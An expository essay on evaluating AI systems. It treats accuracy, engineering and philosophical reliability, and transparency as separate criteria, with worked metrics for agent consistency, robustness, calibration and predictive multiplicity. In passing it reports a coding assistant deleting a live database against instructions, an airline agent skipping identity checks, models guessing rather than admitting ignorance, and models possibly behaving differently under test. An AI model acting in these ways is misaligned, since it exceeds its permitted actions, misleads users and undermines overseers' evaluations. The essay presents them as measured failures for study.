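# Transparency, Accuracy and Reliability as Separate Criteria for Evaluating AI Systems

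## What accuracy, reliability and transparency each tell you

Accuracy is the share of an AI system's outputs that are correct on a given set of test cases. Reliability covers how consistently the system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, how predictable its failures are, and how much harm they do. Transparency covers what people can know about the system, including the data behind it and how it turns an input into an output.

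The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats these properties separately in its framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. The relevant chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has separate entries for validity and reliability, for transparency, and for explainability and interpretability. In practice, evaluators rely heavily on accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that most evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as editing code or managing a database) focus on the average task success rate. This would do little harm if evaluators could also judge reliability and transparency from a good accuracy score.

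### How evaluators compute accuracy

To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs test inputs that someone has already labelled with the correct answer. The evaluator runs the system on each input, compares the output with the label, and divides the number of matches by the number of inputs.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real example. A model called ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Because the model's output is a probability, somebody has to choose a threshold above which a patient counts as high risk. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the results are these:

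| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label: high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Model's label: low risk | 20 | 296 |

The model is right about 414 + 296 = 710 women, so its accuracy is 710/894, or 79%.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the model labels high risk (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom the model labels low risk (296 of 460, or 64%). ADNEX therefore misses few cancers but raises many false alarms, and readers can't tell this from the 79% accuracy figure alone. The imbalance is deliberate, because a 10% threshold means that clinicians will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that a patient with cancer needs. The accuracy calculation, however, gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

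The problem gets worse when an illness is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model labels all 1,000 healthy. It is right about the 950 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 95%. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero. A second model finds 45 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy ones. It is right about 45 + 855 = 900 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. An evaluator who ranks the two by accuracy will prefer the first model, even though only the second detects any ill patients.

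Van Calster and colleagues point out that the rarer the illness, the easier it is to beat a working model's accuracy this way. Medical data often contain far fewer cases with a disease than without it. *A comprehensive study on cervical cancer diagnosis using deep learning* (Kannadoss and Rangasamy, 2026), which reviewed 63 studies, describes this imbalance as a fundamental limitation of medical databases. Benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones, so training tends to bias models towards the majority, which is likely to lead to misclassified cancers and late diagnoses.

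Many systems also attach a confidence to their outputs. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If a model gives 200 patients a 30% risk each, about 60 of them should turn out to be ill. ADNEX was less well calibrated than its other scores might suggest, as the women in the test had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Good calibration is not enough either. A model that gives a 5% risk to each of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated for that group, but it cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

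Improving a model's calibration can lower its accuracy. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to fit the observed outcomes better, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The corrected estimates put more women with cancer above the threshold, but also more women with benign tumours.

### Two senses of "reliability"

In engineering, a reliable item is one that performs as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions, a definition NIST takes from an international standard. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the same idea to AI and insist that a claim of reliability include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same, so a new model version or a changed database can invalidate it. They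 argue that average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures capability but does not test the broader claim of reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control handle the matter, and found four recurring components, for which they then devised twelve metrics:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under identical conditions.
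- Robustness: performance holds up, or declines gently, when conditions depart from the normal.
- Predictability: the system's stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail. (Calibration belongs here as well.)
- Safety: the harm stays within bounds when the system does fail.

Accuracy does not measure how consistently an agent performs or how serious its failures are. In a hypothetical case, two agents attempt the same ten tasks, ten times each. The first completes the same eight tasks every time and always fails the other two. The second completes each task eight times out of ten, with no pattern to the failures. Both are 80% accurate, but the first agent's owner can give the two failed tasks to a person and rely on the agent for the rest, while the second agent's owner has to check every result. Accuracy also counts a badly formatted answer the same as a disastrous error. Rabanser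 and colleagues cite one incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Sources disagree about whether reliability includes correctness. The standard that NIST quotes seems to include it, since "as required" presumably covers getting the answer right. Rabanser and colleagues design their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits and a very capable one can be unreliable. Pan and colleagues use a broader definition for systems that generate text, counting a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. Under that definition, an evaluator would have to examine the reasoning as well as the final answers to establish reliability, which is already a step towards transparency. Leaving correctness and reasoning out of the definition has the practical advantage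 that evaluators can then investigate whether consistent systems are also accurate or open to inspection.

Philosophers use "reliability" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the leading version of reliabilism to Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. A process is reliable in this sense if most of the beliefs it produces are true, as with ordinary perception and memory but not wishful thinking. Goldman left the exact proportion vague, though it must be well above one half. David Armstrong had earlier compared a reliably produced belief to the reading of a good thermometer.

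The philosophers' sense of reliability is therefore close to accuracy, though some versions also count how the process would perform in circumstances that never arise, whereas an accuracy score covers only the cases in the test. It differs much more from the engineers' sense. The agent with the patternless failures is right 80% of the time, which may well be enough for a philosopher but would alarm an engineer. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is the opposite case, because it is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Even the model that labels all 1,000 patients healthy has a truth-ratio of 95%.

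The difference matters for computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone knows how it works. This view uses "reliable" in the philosophers' sense, and evidence of a high ratio of true outputs does not show that a system is steady or that its failures are mild. The philosophical theory also faces an old objection. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is perfectly reliable but who has no reason to think he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour's intuition was that this belief is unjustified, however good the process that produced it. Reliabilists have several replies, but the case remains a standard challenge to the idea that a good track record is enough to justify a belief.

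### What "transparency" covers

"Transparency" refers to several things, and naming them separately clears up most of the confusion about it. For example, a bank might use a model to decide on loan applications.

Disclosure is information that a developer publishes about a system's data, construction, testing and use. For example, the bank could publish which past loans the model learned from, what the model is for, and how often it erred in testing.

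Interpretability is how well people can follow a model's own workings from input to output. A loan officer can add up a score by hand from a short table of points (so many for income, so many off for missed payments), but nobody can calculate one by hand from a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. According to *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023), interpretability depends on the model's size, whether its parts stand for anything a person would recognise, and how intricately the inputs interact.

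An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, and it often comes from a separate method applied afterwards. For example, a rejected applicant might receive a letter stating that existing debts counted most against the application. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools for producing explanations, including LIME, a common one. LIME fits a simple surrogate model that imitates the complex model's behaviour around a single case and shows which inputs mattered. A separate test is needed to check whether the explanation is faithful, meaning true of what the complex model did.

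A bank can disclose a model without making it understandable, for example by publishing a hundred pages about a neural network that no one can follow. It can also keep a simple points table secret, so that its staff can interpret the model but applicants cannot. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity, the lack of transparency, as a relation between a system and a person. Anyone who calls a system transparent without specifying to whom has therefore made an incomplete claim. "Shallow" opacity affects only the people the system is used on, and the institution could remove it if it wished. With "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts do not know what the system does either. With "deep" opacity, they could not possibly find out.

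The literature does not use these words consistently. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven documents, among them the EU's AI Act and several standards and guidelines, and found no widely accepted definition of transparency. The documents differ partly on what to reveal, such as where the data came from, what the system cannot do, or that the user is talking to a machine. The use of "explainability" and "interpretability" is even less consistent, because some authors give them opposite meanings. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, by Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), distinguishes them in yet another way. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, criticizes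 the inconsistent terminology and adopts "explainability" as the general word.

| Source | "Explainability" | "Interpretability" |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | How the system reached a decision | Why it reached that decision, and what the output means to the user |
| Garouani and colleagues | Why the system reached a decision | How it reached that decision |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Whether people can connect the model to existing knowledge of the field | Whether people can understand or approximate the model's inner workings |
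| ISO/IEC | Whatever enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Covered by "explainability" |

### Whether one score can stand in for another

Accuracy and transparency do not entail each other. One example of an accurate system that is not transparent, and one of a transparent system that is not accurate, are enough to show this.

Newton's law of gravity is both accurate and transparent. It predicts the motion of a thrown ball or a planet very well, and a student can follow every step from input to output. The law is not an AI system, but Gambhir and colleagues treat machine-learned models as differing from such laws only in size, and they suggest that shallow decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) can be just as easy to follow.

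AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins very accurately, but Gambhir and colleagues call it extremely difficult to interpret. People understand parts of it, including how its design uses the evolutionary history of proteins, so it is not completely opaque.

*Inaccurate and transparent.* Take the rule "label everyone healthy" and apply it to the 894 women in the ADNEX test. Anyone can understand the rule completely. It would be right about the 460 women with benign tumours, which is 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. (The same rule scored 95% on the 1,000 patients. An accuracy figure always belongs to a system and a set of test cases together.)

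Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, an incident that Pan and colleagues list among recent AI failures. The chatbot's answer was inaccurate, though one wrong answer does not establish an error rate. The chatbot was also opaque, because a customer cannot see how such a program composes its replies.

These examples settle whether one property entails another, but not whether an evaluator could estimate one property from a score for another. Accuracy could substitute for a measurement of transparency if systems with the same accuracy had nearly the same transparency, at least among the systems the evaluator is likely to meet. In the same way, a teacher could make a decent guess at a child's height from the child's shoe size, even though shoe size does not entail height. The substitution would fail if many systems in real use matched on accuracy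 but differed widely in transparency. The same test applies to accuracy and reliability, to reliability and transparency, and to each pair in reverse.

Publishing an accuracy figure is a form of transparency. The ISO and IEC definitions collected in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* include performance among the information that a transparent system can make available. However, the size of an accuracy figure does not show how open the developer has been. A developer who reports an accuracy of 60% has disclosed as much as one who reports 99%.

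The same name is often used for a different claim, that a sufficiently reliable system does not need to be transparent. This claim is about what users and regulators need, and it could be true even if a system's score on one criterion does not predict its score on any other. Someone who makes it still has to know that the system is reliable, and transparency may matter for that in a way that accuracy does not. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but says it is hard to determine whether an opaque system has qualities like accuracy, particularly as complex systems change over time.

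## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

To measure reliability, an evaluator has to run the same system on the same tasks many times, sometimes under changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues compute twelve metrics from the results, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. The evaluator runs every task several times and works out p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. Then:

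> outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

A task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of attempts in which the agent completes the task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never completes the task, and 0 if it does so exactly half the time. The formula rescales the variance of success-or-failure results, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

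The formula gives very different scores to the two equally accurate agents described earlier. Suppose they attempt each of the ten tasks five times. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks, and Agent B completes each task four times out of five.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Value of p | 1 for eight tasks, 0 for two | 0.8 for all ten tasks |
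| Score for each task | 1 | (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 8 | 0 |

Agent B is worse only for some purposes. A programmer who can run it five times and keep whichever result passes the tests would complete all ten tasks. An airline that uses it to answer refund requests has only one attempt per customer, and customers with identical claims would get different answers.

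With only five runs per task, the formula overstates the reliability of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and some tasks will split four to one or five to nil by chance.

The other consistency metrics concern how the agent reaches its result. One compares how often each type of action occurs across runs, and another compares the order of the actions. A coding agent that always reads files, edits them and runs tests, but in a different order each time, scores well on the first but badly on the second. Resource consistency falls when the cost, time or number of calls to other software varies a lot between runs.

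Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, which would score well on consistency but be of little use. They suggest that evaluators leave out or reweight any metric that conflicts with the system's purpose.

### Robustness

The robustness metrics compare accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. For rephrased instructions, the formula is:

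> prompt robustness = accuracy with rephrased instructions ÷ accuracy with the original instructions (with a maximum of 1)

If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% when they are rephrased, its prompt robustness is 60/80 = 0.75. Fault robustness is the same ratio for runs in which the evaluator causes tool failures, such as a web search timing out. Environment robustness is the same ratio for runs in which the format of data changes without changing its meaning, for example when a database returns "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15".

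Because the ratio compares totals, it can miss large changes in individual results. An agent given ten tasks might complete only tasks 1 to 5 as originally worded, and only tasks 6 to 10 after rephrasing. Its accuracy would be 50% both times, so its prompt robustness would be a perfect 1, even though the rewording reversed every result.

### Predictability

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues need the agent's confidence, which they obtain simply by asking. When the agent finishes a task, they prompt it to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it is that the result is correct. They then sort the tasks into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

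> calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the tasks) × (the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence)

The calibration score is 1 minus this error. Since good calibration alone gives no warning of which tasks will fail, a separate metric, discrimination, covers that. The evaluator pairs every task that succeeded with every task that failed:

> discrimination = the share of these pairs in which the successful task had the higher confidence

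A score of 1 means the agent was always more confident about its successes than its failures, while random confidence ratings would score 0.5 on average.

Two hypothetical agents each complete eight tasks out of ten. The first reports 80% confidence every time, so its calibration error is zero, but its owner can't tell from these reports which two results to check. The second reports 95% confidence for its eight successes and 30% for its two failures. Its calibration error is higher, at 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, but it is more useful because its discrimination is perfect.

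A third metric, based on the Brier score, combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that reports 80% confidence every time scores 0.84, and the one that reports lower confidence when it fails scores 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues use this metric alone as their summary of predictability.

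### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

"Safety" here means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. A customer-service agent's rules might require it to verify a caller's identity and refund the right amount. A language model reads the record of each task, lists any violations and rates the severity of each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts.

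> safety = 1 − (the share of tasks with a violation) × (the average severity in those tasks)

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare and an average would hide them. They treat safety as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 99 tasks and deletes a company's database in the hundredth. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth item in the average, the deletion would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a slight improvement in consistency could make up for it.

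The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it is also an average. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks gets 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same score as the agent that deleted the database. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent would need to see the severe violations individually.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and here the agents changed and cancelled airline bookings. An agent succeeds at a τ-bench task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

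Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how it chose words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also had GPT-4o rephrase each task five ways in the style of a real user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they injected faults into 20% of the agents' tool calls, and in others they changed the format of the data.

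Accuracy rose steadily across roughly two years of models, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, whereas on GAIA they use the open web, where they can fail in many more ways.

The components did not move together:

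- Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents often failed at tasks that they had completed in another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models coped well with injected faults and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were merely rephrased, especially on GAIA.
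- Calibration improved noticeably, above all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the results to trust.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Accuracy and reliability had unequal room to improve, so the headline comparison needs some care. Scores for fault and environment robustness were already close to 1 for most models, and they make up two-thirds of the robustness score. The fault test may also have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the failure to the agent, and these retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only about one time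 in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105). With faults in 20% of calls, the agent would face a lasting failure in only about 2% of all calls. A harsher test might have separated the models better, and could have shown either more progress or less. The low outcome consistency and uneven discrimination do not depend on this problem, so they are stronger evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of agent tasks, and they ran each model inside only one set of supporting software per benchmark. They used a language model to judge safety, and it has reliability problems of its own. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The choice of metrics and their equal weighting are also matters of judgement.

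In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure. Calculating it requires an agreed definition of failure and a known pattern of use, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that neither yet exists for AI agents. They offer their metrics as a working substitute, so an overall score of 0.9 does not mean that an agent has a 90% chance of running for a week without failure.

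### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a benchmark can distort both reliability and accuracy scores. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 were faulty, with incorrect answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the remaining 26 tasks and compared those results with results on all 50.

Accuracy was much higher on the corrected set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness did not generally improve.

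Suppose that an agent completes all ten tasks in a test correctly in every run and reports 95% confidence. If the answer key is wrong for two of the tasks, the agent's measured accuracy drops from 100% to 80%. Its calibration error rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which makes it look overconfident even though the error is in the key. Its outcome consistency remains 1 because it "fails" the same two tasks in every run, so a stable outcome consistency score doesn't show that the grading is correct.

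### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Developers have released stronger models since Rabanser and colleagues ran their experiment. There is evidence on one aspect of these newer models' predictability, which is whether they admit when they do not know an answer.

Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing. A model with a one-in-four chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average if it guesses, and nothing if it declines to answer. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the same guess would lose half a point on average. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that grading without such a penalty encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the company's benchmark of factual questions, which penalizes wrong answers.

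The benchmark also yields two percentages. One is accuracy, for which an unanswered question counts the same as a wrong answer. The other is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, and it is in effect a guessing rate. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30, its accuracy is 60% and its guessing rate is 10/40, or 25%.

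Models with similar overall results can differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 guessing rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two scored 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, according to its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That article ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second both overall and for factual accuracy, but the model's guessing rate was 59%.

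The guessing rates of an earlier pair differed even more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the version of the index used in September. In October, their guessing rates were 4% and 50%, respectively.

A model can be more accurate than another from the same developer and still guess more. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, but Artificial Analysis found that Carbon also had a higher guessing rate, at 11% against 4%. Models with nearly equal scores on the general index also differ widely in how much they guess, which is more striking because the index includes the factual benchmark as one of its nine parts and so is not wholly separate from guessing.

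However, a model with a high guessing rate can still give trustworthy answers. On 100 questions, a model with an accuracy of 90% and a guessing rate of 60% gets 90 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. A model with an accuracy of 40% and a guessing rate of 10% gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Both give six wrong answers, but these make up about 6% of the first model's answers and 13% of the second's. Judging how far to trust an answer therefore requires the accuracy as well as the guessing rate.

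Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and therefore declines to answer or refers the matter to a person. A plain accuracy score would count either response as a failure.

### How independent the metrics are

Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy. The metrics are independent in the sense that an accuracy score does not usually determine the reliability scores, but the two are still mathematically connected.

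An agent that fails every task in every run has an outcome consistency of 1. If it also reports zero confidence every time, its calibration and Brier-based score are also perfect. Its robustness is undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. In practice, some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is likely because these models fail the hard questions every time.

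Accuracy also sets a lower limit on outcome consistency. For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task, as Agent B does. It is highest when the agent always completes some tasks and never completes the others, as Agent A does. The possible range is therefore:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible outcome consistency |
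|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

The Brier-based score is similarly linked to accuracy. An agent that always reports its own average accuracy as its confidence gives no indication of which tasks will fail, yet it scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy, 0.84 at 80% and 0.95 at 95%. Part of any rise in the overall reliability score could therefore come from higher accuracy alone.

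The robustness ratios use accuracy as their baseline, so they are hard to interpret without the accuracy figures and can make comparisons between agents misleading. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when tasks are rephrased scores 0.8, while one that falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.9. The second is more robust by this measure, although the first still completes twice as many of the rephrased tasks.

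These links give some support to the objection, discussed by Rabanser and colleagues, that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy must be consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always expressing certainty. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep devising harder ones. The two agents show that consistency can still be anywhere from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy.

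Another weakness of the objection is that even a perfect benchmark score covers only the conditions the benchmark tests. The same model might fail when a user rephrases the request or a database changes its format. It might also complete every task while breaking rules. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The task counts as a success, and no harm results if the caller is the real customer. But anyone who guessed a booking reference could avoid the identity check in the same way. High accuracy would make reliability redundant only if it held under all the conditions that matter and if "correct" included following the rules.

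### What an evaluator needs to know about the system

None of the twelve metrics requires any knowledge of how the system works. An evaluator can compute them all from records of its behaviour:

| Metrics | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure in repeated runs |
| Consistency of actions (two metrics) | The type and order of the agent's actions |
| Resource consistency | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
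| Prompt, fault and environment robustness | Success or failure under normal and changed conditions |
| Calibration, discrimination and the Brier-based score | The agent's stated confidence, and success or failure |
| Compliance and severity of harm | A transcript of the conversation and actions, checked against a list of rules |

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity or from the probabilities it assigns to possible words, but customers who use leading models through the standard interfaces cannot see either. This is partly why Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reported confidence.

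An evaluator who sees only the final answers can't compare the order of actions or check whether the agent verified a caller's identity, so the developer or operator has to make the logs available. This access is closer to disclosure than to interpretability, because the evaluator can note that an agent called a refund tool before checking the customer's account without knowing what calculations led the model to do so.

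All twelve are therefore behavioural tests and share the limits of such tests. For example, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. They also can't establish reliability in the broader sense used by Pan and colleagues, who count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. An agent that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning on every run, under every rephrasing and with well-calibrated confidence will have excellent scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The safety metrics would reveal a problem only if the invalid reasoning led the agent to visibly break the rules.

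## Why systems with equal scores can work differently

Accuracy and the twelve reliability metrics all describe a system's behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different inner workings. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built an example using the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One way is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another is to look for duplicates by counting, because ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no duplicates must include them all. Sun and Toneva devised six procedures, four that sort and two that count. They hard-coded each one into a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so nobody could tell from the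 scores which ones sort and which ones count.

Sun and Toneva chose the procedures themselves, so their networks show that systems with equal scores can use different mechanisms, but not how often ordinary training produces such differences.

### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose that two classifiers answer yes or no to the same 1,000 cases, and each is 90% accurate. Each makes 100 errors. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so the two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong:

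> disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × (cases that both get wrong)

| Cases that both get wrong | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 10 (the expected number if their errors are unrelated) | 180 |
| 0 | 200 |

If the cases are loan applications, up to 200 applicants could get a different decision depending on which model the bank picks, although the bank would report the same accuracy either way.

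*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a general version. If the best model has an error rate of R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of the cases. A model that is 90% accurate and a competitor that is 89% accurate could disagree on up to 210 cases in 1,000. The limit is lower for more accurate models, and two that are 99% accurate can disagree on at most 20 cases in 1,000.

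Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer replaced the chosen model with a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a different prediction. In their toy example, 100 cases fall into four groups of 25, and each of the four best linear classifiers gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%, but ambiguity is 100% because every prediction depends on the choice of model.

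On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending that the news organization ProPublica published, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with its predictions for over 17% of the people. The choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%.

Two models that give the same output on every test case may still work differently. If the applicants in the test data with high incomes are the same ones with large savings, one model could rely on income and another on savings and still produce identical results. Their outputs would differ for an applicant with a high income and no savings.

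### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different, equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set collects these models. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, define it as:

> RS(ε, f_ref, F) = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R(f_ref) + ε }

Here F is the collection of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. R(f) is the expected error of model f, f_ref is a reference model (usually the best in F), and ε is the chosen margin. If the best model has an error rate of 10% and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F with an error rate of 11% or less. Researchers cannot compute the expected error over all possible cases, so they use the error on the data they have. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and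 colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses a validation set (data kept back from training).

Finding every model that scores about equally well is hard even for simple models. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees that check up to four features in a row (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*). Algorithms shorten the search by discarding whole families of trees at once.

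Suppose the best tree makes 100 errors and the margin allows up to 110. This example ignores the penalty that real algorithms also place on larger trees. The algorithm considers a possible first question that splits the cases into two halves. If the best subtrees for the halves make 60 and 55 errors, every tree that begins with this question makes at least 115 errors, and the algorithm can drop them all. If the best subtrees make 60 and 45 errors, some of these trees qualify. The algorithm then repeats the procedure within each half, allowing up to 65 errors in the first because the second makes at least 45.

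This finds the whole set when the errors of the best subtrees are known exactly. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that lists the trees from best to worst until it reaches the limit. Heile and colleagues save time and memory by estimating the subtrees' errors with a fast approximate method, and still recover almost the entire set in most of their tests. These methods usually need yes-or-no features, so a developer first has to turn a feature such as age into questions like "over 40?". *ArborEnum* (2026) removes this restriction and can list the complete set for many datasets with continuous features.

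For most other kinds of model, researchers can only sample the good ones. The simplest way, as Ewald and colleagues describe, is to draw many model settings at random, train and score a model with each, and keep the models that score within the margin. Their own algorithm searches the settings more selectively and covers several kinds of model at once. A sample can reveal disagreement, but good models outside it may disagree more.

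Models with similar performance can rely on different inputs. Spieker and colleagues trained 100 tree-based models to identify which object in a driving scene had caused a car's action. All 100 performed within 2% of one another, but they differed significantly in which features the researchers' explanation method ranked as important. Ewald and colleagues also found that feature importance can vary substantially between kinds of model with similar performance. Some researchers see this variety as an opportunity, because a large set of similarly performing models may well include a simple one that people can follow.

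### How many models a test cannot separate

The margin ε may look like an arbitrary choice, but sampling error forces some margin on any evaluator. Suppose the 1,000 test cases are a random sample of those the model will meet, and it gets 900 right. The standard error of the score is:

> √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or just under one percentage point

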